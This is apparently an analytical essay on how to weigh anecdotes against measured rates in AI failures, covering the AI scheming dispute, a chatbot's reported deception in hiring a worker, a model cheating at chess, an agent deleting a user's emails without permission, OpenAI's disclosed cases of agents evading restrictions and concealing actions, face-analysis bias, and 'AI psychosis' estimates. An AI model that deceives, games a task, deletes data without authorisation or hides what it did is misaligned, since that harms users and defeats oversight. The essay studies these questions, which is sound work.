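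Most anecdotes are never checked by follow-up studies. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) looked for such studies of 63 suspected reactions that journals had reported in 1997. By 2003 nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. The other 60 reports could be true or false. Two standard reference works had still added warnings, one about 15 of the drugs and the other about seven, though in each work only one of the added reactions had been confirmed.

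The case for publishing anecdotes anyway is that serious problems usually surface through them. Venning's *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983) traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. The study included only reactions already known to be real, so it can't show how many anecdotes are false alarms.

Vandenbroucke likewise argues that case reports are good at detecting new problems but less reliable as a basis for decisions. His "rule of four", drawn from research on toxic workplaces, is that a doctor is likely to discover a hazard unaided only if it makes a disease at least four times as common and the doctor sees at least four cases within a short time. Detecting smaller increases in common diseases requires systematic monitoring. Similarly, a support engineer would notice a strange new crash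 long before noticing that wrong answers had risen by a fifth.

Even a rough denominator can correct a conclusion drawn from an anecdote. The first patient described with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, was a pregnant woman in 1888, and doctors listed pregnancy as a possible cause from then on. Vandenbroucke points out that later reports were few considering how many women had been pregnant since. Researchers came to question the link because of that comparison, a new series of cases, and the fact that several patients did not improve after pregnancy.

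AI researchers can often repeat a failure more easily than doctors can. A doctor who suspects a drug harmed a patient may give it to them one more time, if that is ethical. A researcher who has saved the starting conditions of a failure can often rerun the agent 1,000 times. The researcher can then estimate how often the agent fails in that situation, but not how often the situation arises.

### The dispute over AI scheming

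Research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend, has drawn the sharpest criticism for relying on anecdotes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also ran the test in Christiano's sock-puppet story, and they say the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously.

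Researchers who taught apes to sign had plenty of good anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But the researchers picked out impressive combinations without working out how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce one. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

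Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a famous story about GPT-4. OpenAI's report on the model describes it posing as a blind person while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie. The story is therefore weak evidence even that GPT-4 would deceive someone without help, and it can't show how often that would happen.

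Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the literature is anecdotal. Most of the papers report percentages, and some include good controls. The problem with those percentages is often the rule for what counts as an instance. One study of how often models cheat at chess found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that simply played badly would count as cheating.

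Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who describes a striking case also say how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

An anecdote can be enough for someone worried about the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues compare a scheming model to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern would distinguish them. The comparison works better for motives than for harm. If an agent breaks into someone's email, the owner has reason to want better security whether or not the agent was scheming. One well-documented case can justify a cheap precaution, though it can't show how much to spend.

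Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for careful experiments, since a study with every possible control might describe a model that nobody uses any more. Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers should sometimes publish early, but think the field has favoured speed too much. But counting the attempts adds little delay, because a researcher who has run 50 sessions only has to report all 50.

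Some researchers would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence how evidence is assessed invites groupthink. High stakes can justify acting at a lower probability of disaster without changing the estimate of that probability. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, so its supporters don't need to argue that the disaster is likely.

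A stronger objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it has no tendency to do so. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a model that reliably follows instructions poses a different order of risk, because people can tell it what to do. Such a model would still be dangerous if the person giving the instructions meant harm, though the danger would then be misuse rather than loss of control.

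Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept much of the criticism, including that experiments can't show how common scheming is in real use. They responded by gathering 698 incidents from conversations that people had posted on X. These incidents come from real use, so the complaint about contrived tests doesn't apply, but people chose what to post and nobody knows how many conversations went unposted. The collection is much stronger evidence than any single anecdote that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but how often it occurs remains unknown.

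### How often agents delete email

Yue's account doesn't meet the conditions for a claim about how often the system fails across all users. The coverage mentions weeks of trials but not how many requests she made, and a post saying that her agent had waited for permission as instructed would have been unlikely to make headlines. Her job also made the story more newsworthy, and an accountant who lost the same 200 emails would probably not have reached the news. Fortune (2026) notes that Yue had a modest following, yet for a day she was the most talked-about person at Meta.

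Accounts from happy users are also a selected sample. Goldman contrasts Yue's post with one by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent did "eight hours of work while you slept" and felt like a best friend. One disaster and one success don't imply that agents fail half the time, though presenting them together may look balanced.

Suppose 100,000 people each gave such an agent 50 tasks in their inboxes, or 5 million tasks in all. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 500 failures, and a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would produce about five. At either rate, the chance of at least one failure would be more than 99%. If at least one of those failures was sure to be reported in the news, a report that the agent had failed should hardly change anyone's view of which rate is right.

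Yue had reason to conclude more. She would have known the result whether or not the agent failed, and it apparently failed the first time she connected it to her real inbox. One failure in one use gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 2.5% to 100%. That is very wide, but it excludes reassuringly low rates, at least for her agent, her inbox and her way of giving instructions. She could reasonably stop using the agent because of this failure, even though other users could learn little from it about their own risk.

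For everyone else, the mechanism is the most useful part of the story, because it breaks an unknown rate into parts that people can measure:

failure rate = share of tasks with a compaction × chance that it drops the instruction × chance that the agent then deletes without asking

If 2% of tasks involved a compaction, 10% of those compactions lost the instruction, and the agent went ahead in half of those cases, one task in 1,000 would fail this way. These figures are invented, but a developer could find the first in usage logs and the other two by running the agent on copies of inboxes of different sizes. The developer could also test a fix, such as keeping the user's instruction out of the text that the software condenses. If 300 runs with large inboxes and the fix in place produced no unauthorised deletions, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% for the failure rate in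 such inboxes.

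## Whose experience counts, and evidence that cannot be shared

A developer might never have tested agents on very large inboxes if Yue had not lost her email and said so. Which failures researchers measure depends partly on who runs into them and whether anyone listens. People harmed by an AI system often notice failures its developers miss, but the developers may not believe them. Staff at AI companies see failures that outsiders can't, but may not be free to describe them.

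### Standpoint theory

*Standpoint theory* is a family of views about how people's place in society affects what they know. It grew out of the Marxist idea that workers can see things about an economy that their employers overlook. In the 1970s and 1980s feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding applied the idea to women, and Harding set out a full version in the 1991 book *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?*

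In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) advises researchers to "start thought from marginalized lives". In an example Harding takes from Smith, women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes. This frees some men to spend their days on abstract problems, and those men tend not to see the caring as work. Someone who starts from these women's lives will ask why society divides the work this way and how it affects the economy.

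The advice is mainly about where to find questions. Harding says the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of policymakers. A job applicant with a gap in her work history may suspect that a hiring tool rejects everyone like her, but the explanation could be in training data she will never see.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that if some people know more than others, there has to be a reason, such as better evidence or more practice at interpreting it. Critics often take standpoint theory to mean that all women think alike, or that belonging to an oppressed group makes a person right, but Wylie doubts that any of its advocates ever held either view. Wylie's main example is Blanche, a domestic worker in a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche's employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she checks what she overhears with a network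 of people who know the town's other households. She solves a murder because she has more evidence than the authorities and a strong need to interpret it correctly.

This kind of knowledge has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who points out that oppressed people may understand the daily workings of their oppression without knowing its causes, partly because oppression often denies them education. Workers in Mexico's export factories know how managers get more work out of them, but may not know why the company moved the factory there.

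### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Wylie distinguishes knowledge that fits one setting in detail from knowledge that holds across many settings, and notes that an inquiry can't maximise both. The same trade-off exists between finding a failure and estimating how often it happens.

Suppose 1% of a dictation program's users stammer, and the program fails for half of them and for nobody else. People who stammer will discover the problem quickly, but other users may never hear of it. The program fails for 0.5% of all users. Asked to estimate that share, a user who doesn't stammer and has seen no failures might say zero, which is wrong by half a percentage point, while a user who generalises from a support group for people who stammer might say 50%, which is off by 49.5 points.

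However, if the question is how often the program fails people who stammer, the support group's 50% is correct and the other user's zero is useless. So people who bear a harm may be good judges of how often it happens to people like them, if they know a fair sample of such people. A support group may not be a fair sample, since it probably attracts people with more severe stammers.

Some standpoint theorists claim more than this. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, says that a woman in a philosophy department is usually better placed than a man to know whether it is sexist, and "to what degree". That is plausible in a department of 20 people, where she has probably dealt with everyone, but a similar claim is much less plausible for a product with millions of users, because a user will never meet nearly all of the others.

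Tilton mainly argues against the idea that people in dominant groups can never properly understand an oppression they don't suffer. Some standpoint theorists have made claims that imply this. Tilton considers it false and harmful, because it gives people an excuse to stay ignorant. Harding had also rejected it in 1991. In Tilton's view, a standpoint is a critical understanding that takes work to achieve, and men can achieve a feminist one. If Tilton and Harding are right, a company with no blind employees can't claim that it had no way of knowing how its product fails blind users, because it could have watched some of them use it.

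Another objection is that group membership is a crude guide to what someone has experienced. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a philosophy blog post, accepts that an inquirer who knows only which group two people belong to should ask the one from the oppressed group. But it argues that once the inquirer knows what each person has experienced, that information should largely replace the group label. Surveys that compare the worries of men and women in AI record respondents' gender but not their experiences.

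Listening to members of a group also raises a selection problem, because somebody decides which members to invite. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò observes that access to a newsroom or conference room is itself an advantage, often gained through earlier ones, while the people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison. A researcher who speaks for an affected group on a conference panel may have had less contact with the harm than almost anyone else in the group.

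### Buolamwini and the white mask

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who has dark skin, measured a failure that she had first experienced herself. In a 2016 TED talk, she said that a robot she worked with as a student couldn't detect her face, so she borrowed her roommate's face to finish the project. Later, at a start-up in Hong Kong, a robot built with the same generic software detected everyone in the room except her. At the MIT Media Lab, software again failed to detect her face until she put on a plain white mask.

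The mask made Buolamwini's anecdote stronger evidence than most. The person, camera and room stayed the same, so something about her uncovered face was the problem. This did not prove that skin colour was the cause, because the mask also changed the shape of what the camera saw. She also could not learn from it how often the software failed other people. Software that misses a face once will probably miss it again, so a thousand failures on one face are little better evidence about other people than the first failure.

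In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then measured a related failure. They tested commercial products that label a face as male or female, rather than products that detect faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for a range of skin types and near-equal numbers of men and women. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

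They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. These were the error rates.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines these rates as the share of the software's "female" or "male" labels that were wrong, but the counts show that they are the share of each group that the software mislabelled. IBM's product labelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men, which is 34.7%. The paper seems to have swapped the names of two of its measures, but the figures in the table mean what most readers take them to mean.

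An average can hide a failure of this size. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one of the older photograph collections. At the error rates in the table, IBM's product would have had an overall error rate of about 5% on that mix of faces, not 12%. Informal testing could have missed the problem entirely. Ten lighter-skinned men who tried the product on themselves would have had a 97% chance of seeing no error, whereas three darker-skinned women would have had a 72% chance of seeing at least one.

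Poor photographs were a possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included many darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. In this group, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers still did not blame skin colour alone, because the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

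*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found large improvements in the products that Buolamwini and Gebru had named. Raji and Buolamwini retested those products on the same portraits in August 2018, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Two products outside the first audit, from Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The gap suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to act, though nobody had measured the other two in 2017, and a company could have tuned its product to do well on these portraits.

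In December 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, published tests of 189 face-recognition programs, which check whether two photographs show the same person. Many programs wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The gap varied greatly between programs, and a few that search large databases had no detectable gap. Buolamwini's experience had pointed to a widespread problem, but she could not have learned from it that one supplier's error rate was 20 times another's, or that the size of the gap depended on the task.

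### Which complaints companies accept

After Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates, people cited the figures in newspapers and in testimony to the US Congress. Colleagues often give less weight to a complaint that comes without numbers. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews, held between 2021 and 2023, with 75 people who work on or campaign about technology, most of them in companies. Widder found that ethical concerns gained standing when people expressed them as measurements or backed them with outside authorities, and often lost it when people spoke from personal experience.

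A woman of colour, the only one on her team, worked on a virtual-reality product that showed every user a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and cited research on why diversity attracts customers. When that failed, she told her colleagues how it felt to see hands that weren't hers, but she held back, fearing they would dismiss the problem as a quirk of her identity. They told her that nobody had asked for the feature, and eventually made the hands grey.

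The product gave every user white hands, which was wrong for anyone who didn't have them, and the team could have confirmed this without a survey by putting on a headset. She didn't know how many users minded, and the team was entitled to ask. But a lack of requests from paying customers was poor evidence that few minded, since people who dislike a product often just stop using it.

A man who made deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) used missing numbers in a similar way. He accepted that most deepfakes were pornography but called for an "objective" debate, and said that no one really knew how many users were making it. A woman who finds herself in a pornographic deepfake has been harmed however many users make them, though the number matters to a regulator deciding how much to spend on the problem.

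Widder found some interviewees through earlier ones and doesn't count how many complaints their employers accepted or rejected, so the interviews show that this kind of dismissal happens but not how often. The account of the white hands also comes from one side. A separate study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), drew on 25 interviews with people who promote ethical practice inside technology companies. It found that they met many obstacles, which especially harmed workers from marginalised backgrounds.

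Widder calls the scientific documentation of disparities crucial and wants companies to keep measuring. The worry is that if companies accept only numbers as evidence, the people who first notice a problem will have to do the research before anyone listens, as the woman with the headset did when she went looking for papers. A company could instead treat a credible complaint as a reason to investigate and assign the measurement to someone whose job it is. Some effort would be wasted on false alarms, but a first check often takes little work.

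### What company staff know

Company staff have a different advantage in their access to unreleased models and private logs, but even they can't find everything by testing. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes for OpenAI that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use. In Sheahan's method, an AI model studies users' responses to detect that something went wrong and work out what. Users are therefore the first to notice these failures, but only the company can see that hundreds of them have noticed the same thing.

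Privacy law, trade secrets or their contracts may prevent staff from sharing what they learn. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Outsiders who hear that someone at a laboratory is frightened have to decide how seriously to take that fear without knowing the reason for it.

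### Agreeing without seeing the evidence

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to offer a solution. It applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new estimates for some event are *common knowledge* (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end), the estimates must be equal.

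The theorem doesn't require them to share their evidence. Suppose an insider and an outsider both start by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model often hides its mistakes. The insider reads private logs that are 18 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The outsider reads public test results that are half as likely if it does. Assume the two sets of evidence are independent given whether the model often hides its mistakes.

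- The insider's odds become 1/9 × 18 = 2 to 1, or 67%.
- The outsider's odds become 1/9 × 1/2 = 1 to 18, or about 5%.

When the insider says "67%", the outsider can infer the strength of the insider's evidence. Moving from 10% to 67% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, so the outsider multiplies their own odds of 1/18 by 18 and reaches even odds. The insider does the same with the outsider's 5% and also reaches 50%, though neither has seen the other's evidence.

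The outsider could do this only by knowing the insider's initial estimate. If that estimate was 60%, logs with a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 would have raised it to the same 67%, and the outsider should then move from 5% to about 7%. An outsider who can read the logs can tell which case applies. Otherwise, the outsider has to choose between 50% and 7% by guessing at the insider's character.

Secrecy makes the theorem unusable in practice because, although its conditions could hold without disclosure, nobody can check that they do. Researchers don't share a starting point, as the tester and the builder showed. Outsiders may also doubt that an insider has reasoned well or is telling the truth, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the insider to give the number.

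Philosophers have debated a similar problem, called *peer disagreement*, about what people should do when someone equally intelligent and well informed disagrees with them. In a 1996 essay, Peter van Inwagen wondered how he could keep believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, whom he considered a formidable philosopher, had heard all his arguments and rejected them. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had an insight he couldn't put into words and that Lewis lacked it.

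Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), replies that the other side can claim a private insight too. If each person knows that the other has one, neither has a reason to trust their own more. Feldman holds that evidence of evidence is evidence, so learning that a capable person has grounds for a belief gives others some reason to hold it, even if they never learn the grounds. A defender of van Inwagen can answer that an insight still looks different to the person who has it, and that this person may be unable to treat it as just one of two opinions.

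The dispute between AI insiders and outsiders is easier in one way, because a third party could read the logs, unlike an insight that can't be described. An insider can usually read everything the outsider has read, while the outsider can't read the logs. If the two reason equally well and honestly, the outsider should therefore move further towards the insider's view than the insider moves towards the outsider's. But the insider's colleagues have often seen the same logs. If one of them resigns in alarm and 50 calmly stay, the outsider should count the 50 as evidence too, unless they are staying quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking.

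### Better access and worse incentives

Staff who own shares in their company lose money if the public decides its products are dangerous, which gives them a reason to play down risks. They may also have reasons to exaggerate them. A warning about a model's power can impress investors, and a safety team that finds alarming behaviour has a better case for a larger budget. So how much an outsider learns from an insider's statement depends on how likely the insider would have been to make it even if it were false.

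Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that its model is safe if this is true, and a 60% chance if it has seen serious problems. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of safety. Suppose also that a particular employee has a 5% chance of giving up valuable shares to warn the public if the problems are serious, and a 0.5% chance if they aren't. That warning has a ratio of 10 in favour of serious problems. These numbers are invented, but they show why a statement against the speaker's interest can deserve more weight. But as with the researcher who lost files, the ratio of 10 applies only if the outsider had picked out the employee beforehand, not if a newspaper went looking for someone who had left in alarm.

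Outside reviewers can check some private evidence on the public's behalf. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two parts of a risk report by Anthropic, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer has less to gain than the company from a particular answer. A review's value depends on whether the company or the reviewer chose the records.

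### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI began publishing its own evidence of agents misbehaving after some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases by 16 October. The cases broadly involved agents that got around restrictions, used access nobody had given them, or concealed what they had done. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

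For part of that delay, OpenAI's own staff didn't know about the failures either. In October it added four cases, all from June, and it had been unaware of three of them until August or September. Access to logs helps only once someone has searched them for the right thing, so an outsider who deferred to the company's view of those three incidents in July would have been relying on people who had the records but hadn't found the failures in them.

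The reports give outsiders evidence of what such agents can do and, in some cases, enough detail to argue about why. A critic can no longer assume that the company has seen hidden rule-breaking only in contrived demonstrations. A worried employee can cite a public report instead of asking people to trust a private impression.

The published cases don't give a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and the number of sessions they were drawn from is unknown. They may cluster in May and June because agents behaved worse then, or because staff searched those months harder after the break-in. The dates are also uncertain. Forlini puts the earliest case in January 2026, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, had already reported one from October 2025.

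The procedure for future cases may be more useful than the 19 reports. OpenAI announced it on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers decide against disclosure. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, are given longer. The scheme is voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details.

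A known procedure for disclosing incidents makes a company's silence more informative. Suppose a serious incident has happened and staff have a 50% chance of noticing it within three months. If the company publishes one in five of the incidents it notices, the chance of silence is 90%, so silence favours "no incident" by a ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1. If it publishes nine in ten, the ratio rises to 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8, which is still weak because half of all incidents go unnoticed. If better monitoring also raised the chance of noticing to 95%, the ratio would be about 7.

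Forlini quotes a statement from OpenAI that it had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations. Wider monitoring should make a future absence of reported cases more reassuring, but it will also increase the number of published cases even if agents behave no worse. Outsiders could tell whether an increase came from wider monitoring or worse behavior if each report gave the number of sessions staff had searched and the rule they used to decide what counted as a case. The company could publish both without revealing a user's conversation or how it built the model.

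## Estimating how common "AI psychosis" is by asking people about those they know

If a company reports how many sessions its staff searched, as well as the failures they found, readers can calculate a failure rate. Outsiders can't search those logs, but they can estimate how common a harm is by asking people about those they know. They need to choose whom to ask before knowing the answers, and count people who have nothing to report along with those who do. If 1,000 people chosen this way each have 100 acquaintances, and they report 10 cases of the harm among those acquaintances, the estimated rate is 10 in 100,000.

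Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychosis, particularly delusions, that begins or gets worse while someone is using a chatbot heavily. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, treats a similar term as a description, not a diagnosis. Most of the early evidence came from news stories and reports of single cases, which could not show whether AI psychosis affected one user in a thousand or one in a million.

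### A survey of 4,156 readers

In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his readers. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes how he asked them to take the survey without telling them its subject, so people who knew of a case had no more reason to respond than anyone else. The main question was whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting the respondents themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of the 4,156 people who responded, 98.1% said no and 1.7% said yes.

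Alexander assumed that family and co-workers came to 50 people on average, which made 150 contacts per respondent. A few respondents knew of more than one case, so the total was 77:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 contacts

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

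If AI psychosis affects 1 in 8,000 people a year, someone with 150 contacts has about a 1.8% chance of knowing at least one case, so roughly 18 people at a conference of 1,000 could truthfully say it had happened to someone close to them. Anyone who mistook the 1.7% who knew of a case for the share of people affected would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 140. The 98% who knew of no case would also be wrong to dismiss the problem, because the same rate would mean about 37,000 cases a year in a country of 300 million people.

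Alexander also asked for descriptions, and 66 were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem to involve psychosis (some were about people who treated an AI as a romantic partner). He sorted the other 60 into four groups.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness diagnosed before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
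| No known risk factor, and strange new ideas in someone otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

The last group, which frightens people most, made up six cases, a tenth of the total, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone could produce six when the expected number was anywhere from about 2 to 13. He also placed people in this group when the respondent mentioned no earlier trouble, but a friend might not have known about such trouble.

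The looser figure depends just as much on definitions. The 16 people with strange ideas and the six who did not seem psychotic make up a third of the descriptions. If they were left out, along with the same share of the cases without clear descriptions, the rate would fall to about 1 in 12,000. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the numbers fitted a long tail, in which many people become slightly odder and a few become ill, which would make any cutoff for counting cases arbitrary.

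### From acquaintances to a rate

Alexander's calculation is a simple form of the *network scale-up method*. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace it to the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, after which researchers estimated the number of deaths by asking residents how many of the victims they had known. Others have since used it to count drug users, sex workers and children taken to hospital after choking. The basic formula is:

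share of the population in a group = group members the respondents know ÷ everyone the respondents know

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives an example in which respondents have 100,000 connections in total, 5,000 of them to people who inject drugs, so the estimate is that 5% of the population injects drugs. The method suits rare conditions because the sample consists of the respondents' acquaintances. If Alexander had asked his readers only about themselves, he should have expected to find half a case.

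Laga and colleagues also give a formula for the random error. For a share *p* of the population, it comes to:

standard error = √(p ÷ total contacts)

The standard error for Alexander's survey is about 0.0014 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 6,600. Most of the uncertainty in the looser figure therefore comes from the assumptions rather than chance.

Two readers who share a friend might both report the same case, but this doesn't bias Alexander's estimate of the rate, because they also both count that friend among their contacts. The overlap only makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Alexander raised this worry himself, though he considered double reports unlikely because his readers live all over the world.

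### If 150 is the wrong number

Few people could say how many contacts they have, and the estimate moves in direct proportion to the guess. Researchers who use the scale-up method usually work out the number by asking about groups whose size they already know:

contacts per respondent = reference-group members each respondent knows ÷ share of the population in those groups

Alexander ran such a check by asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. Assuming 150 contacts per reader, the answers implied that 0.3% had an identical twin, compared with a known rate of 0.4%, and that 1.2% were named Michael, compared with 1.3% in the United States. Other guesses at the number of contacts would have fit these rates less well.

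| Assumed contacts | AI psychosis | Named Michael (actual: 1.3%) | Identical twin (actual: 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 in 4,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 150 | 1 in 8,100 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1 in 16,200 | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 600 | 1 in 32,400 | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Using both groups in the formula gives about 132 contacts per reader and a rate of 1 in 7,100. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded and there are only two reference groups. In the simulations that Laga and colleagues describe, the method was close to unbiased with more than 20.

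Comparing against the count of Michaels can't rule out that readers searched a wider circle for AI psychosis. A reader may count Michaels only among close friends, as instructed, but will immediately think of a former classmate who came to believe that ChatGPT was a god. If readers in effect searched 450 people for AI psychosis and 150 for Michaels, both checks would still look good, but the true rate would be about 1 in 24,000. Laga and colleagues report that respondents tend to overcount small groups and undercount large ones.

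### What friends don't know

People who know a friend's name may not know about that friend's illness. In one study that Laga and colleagues cite, people with HIV said that only 49% of their relatives knew they had it. If friends noticed half of all cases of AI psychosis, the true rate would be 1 in 4,000. Alexander accepts that his estimate covers only episodes severe enough for friends to notice.

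Friends can also be wrong in the other direction, by reporting someone who is merely eccentric. Feehan and Salganik point out that earlier users of the method had paid little attention to such false reports, which push the estimate up. The two errors pull against each other:

true rate = reported rate × share of reports that are right ÷ share of friends who would know

If 60% of the reports were correct and half of the affected people's friends knew about their condition, the true rate would be about 1 in 6,700, close to Alexander's figure, but nobody has measured either percentage.

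The estimate can also be skewed if the people respondents know differ from the general population. Doctors know a lot of doctors, and a survey of HIV that interviewed only Florida residents gave an unusually high estimate. Alexander's readers are keener on AI than most people and more open to speculative ideas, which might raise the risk among their friends, but they are also richer and better educated. He guessed that these differences roughly cancel out, and found no difference between American readers and those elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that he did not ask how many of the contacts used chatbots. If half of them did, the rate among users would be twice the rate among contacts.

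People who are becoming psychotic may also withdraw from others, leaving fewer friends to report them. Feehan and Salganik's solution is to interview people who have the condition as well. Every report is made by one person about another, so:

number of people with the condition = total reports ÷ average number of reports about each of them

Imagine a town of 100,000 adults in which 10 have AI psychosis. Each has only 60 acquaintances left, and half of those know about the illness. If researchers asked everyone in the town, they would collect 300 reports. With an assumed 150 contacts per adult, the basic method would give a rate of 1 in 50,000, or two people in the town. If interviews with patients showed that about 30 people knew about each patient's illness, the second formula would give the right answer of 10.

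Patients can't easily say how many people would report them, so Feehan and Salganik suggest asking about particular groups, for example how many widowers a patient knows and how many of those widowers know about the patient's condition. A clinic could ask recovered patients these questions.

A cheaper improvement would be to replace the question about how many people named Michael respondents know with one about something people are as likely to hide as AI psychosis. The survey could ask how many of their contacts had been hospitalized for psychosis unrelated to AI, and compare the answers with hospital records. If respondents knew of only half the expected number, that would be a good reason to double the estimate for AI psychosis.

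### Counts from clinics and from ChatGPT

Later counts look as if they could test Alexander's estimate, but each counted something different.

| Who was counted | Period | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contacts of Alexander's readers | About a year | Signs that a friend noticed | 1 in 8,000 |
| Mental health patients at Vanderbilt | December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use | 1 in 7,700 |
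| ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 1 in 1,400 |
| Mental health professionals | Any time up to early 2026 | Having treated a patient whose beliefs or symptoms AI influenced | 1 in 3 |

The last row comes from a survey of 95 members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry in January and February 2026. Members were asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot or other AI had influenced, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. The same article summarises this as a third of professionals having met, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. That summary would include a patient who asked a chatbot for breathing exercises, although the survey question might not. The question also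 covers good influences as well as bad ones, so neither version counts cases of AI psychosis.

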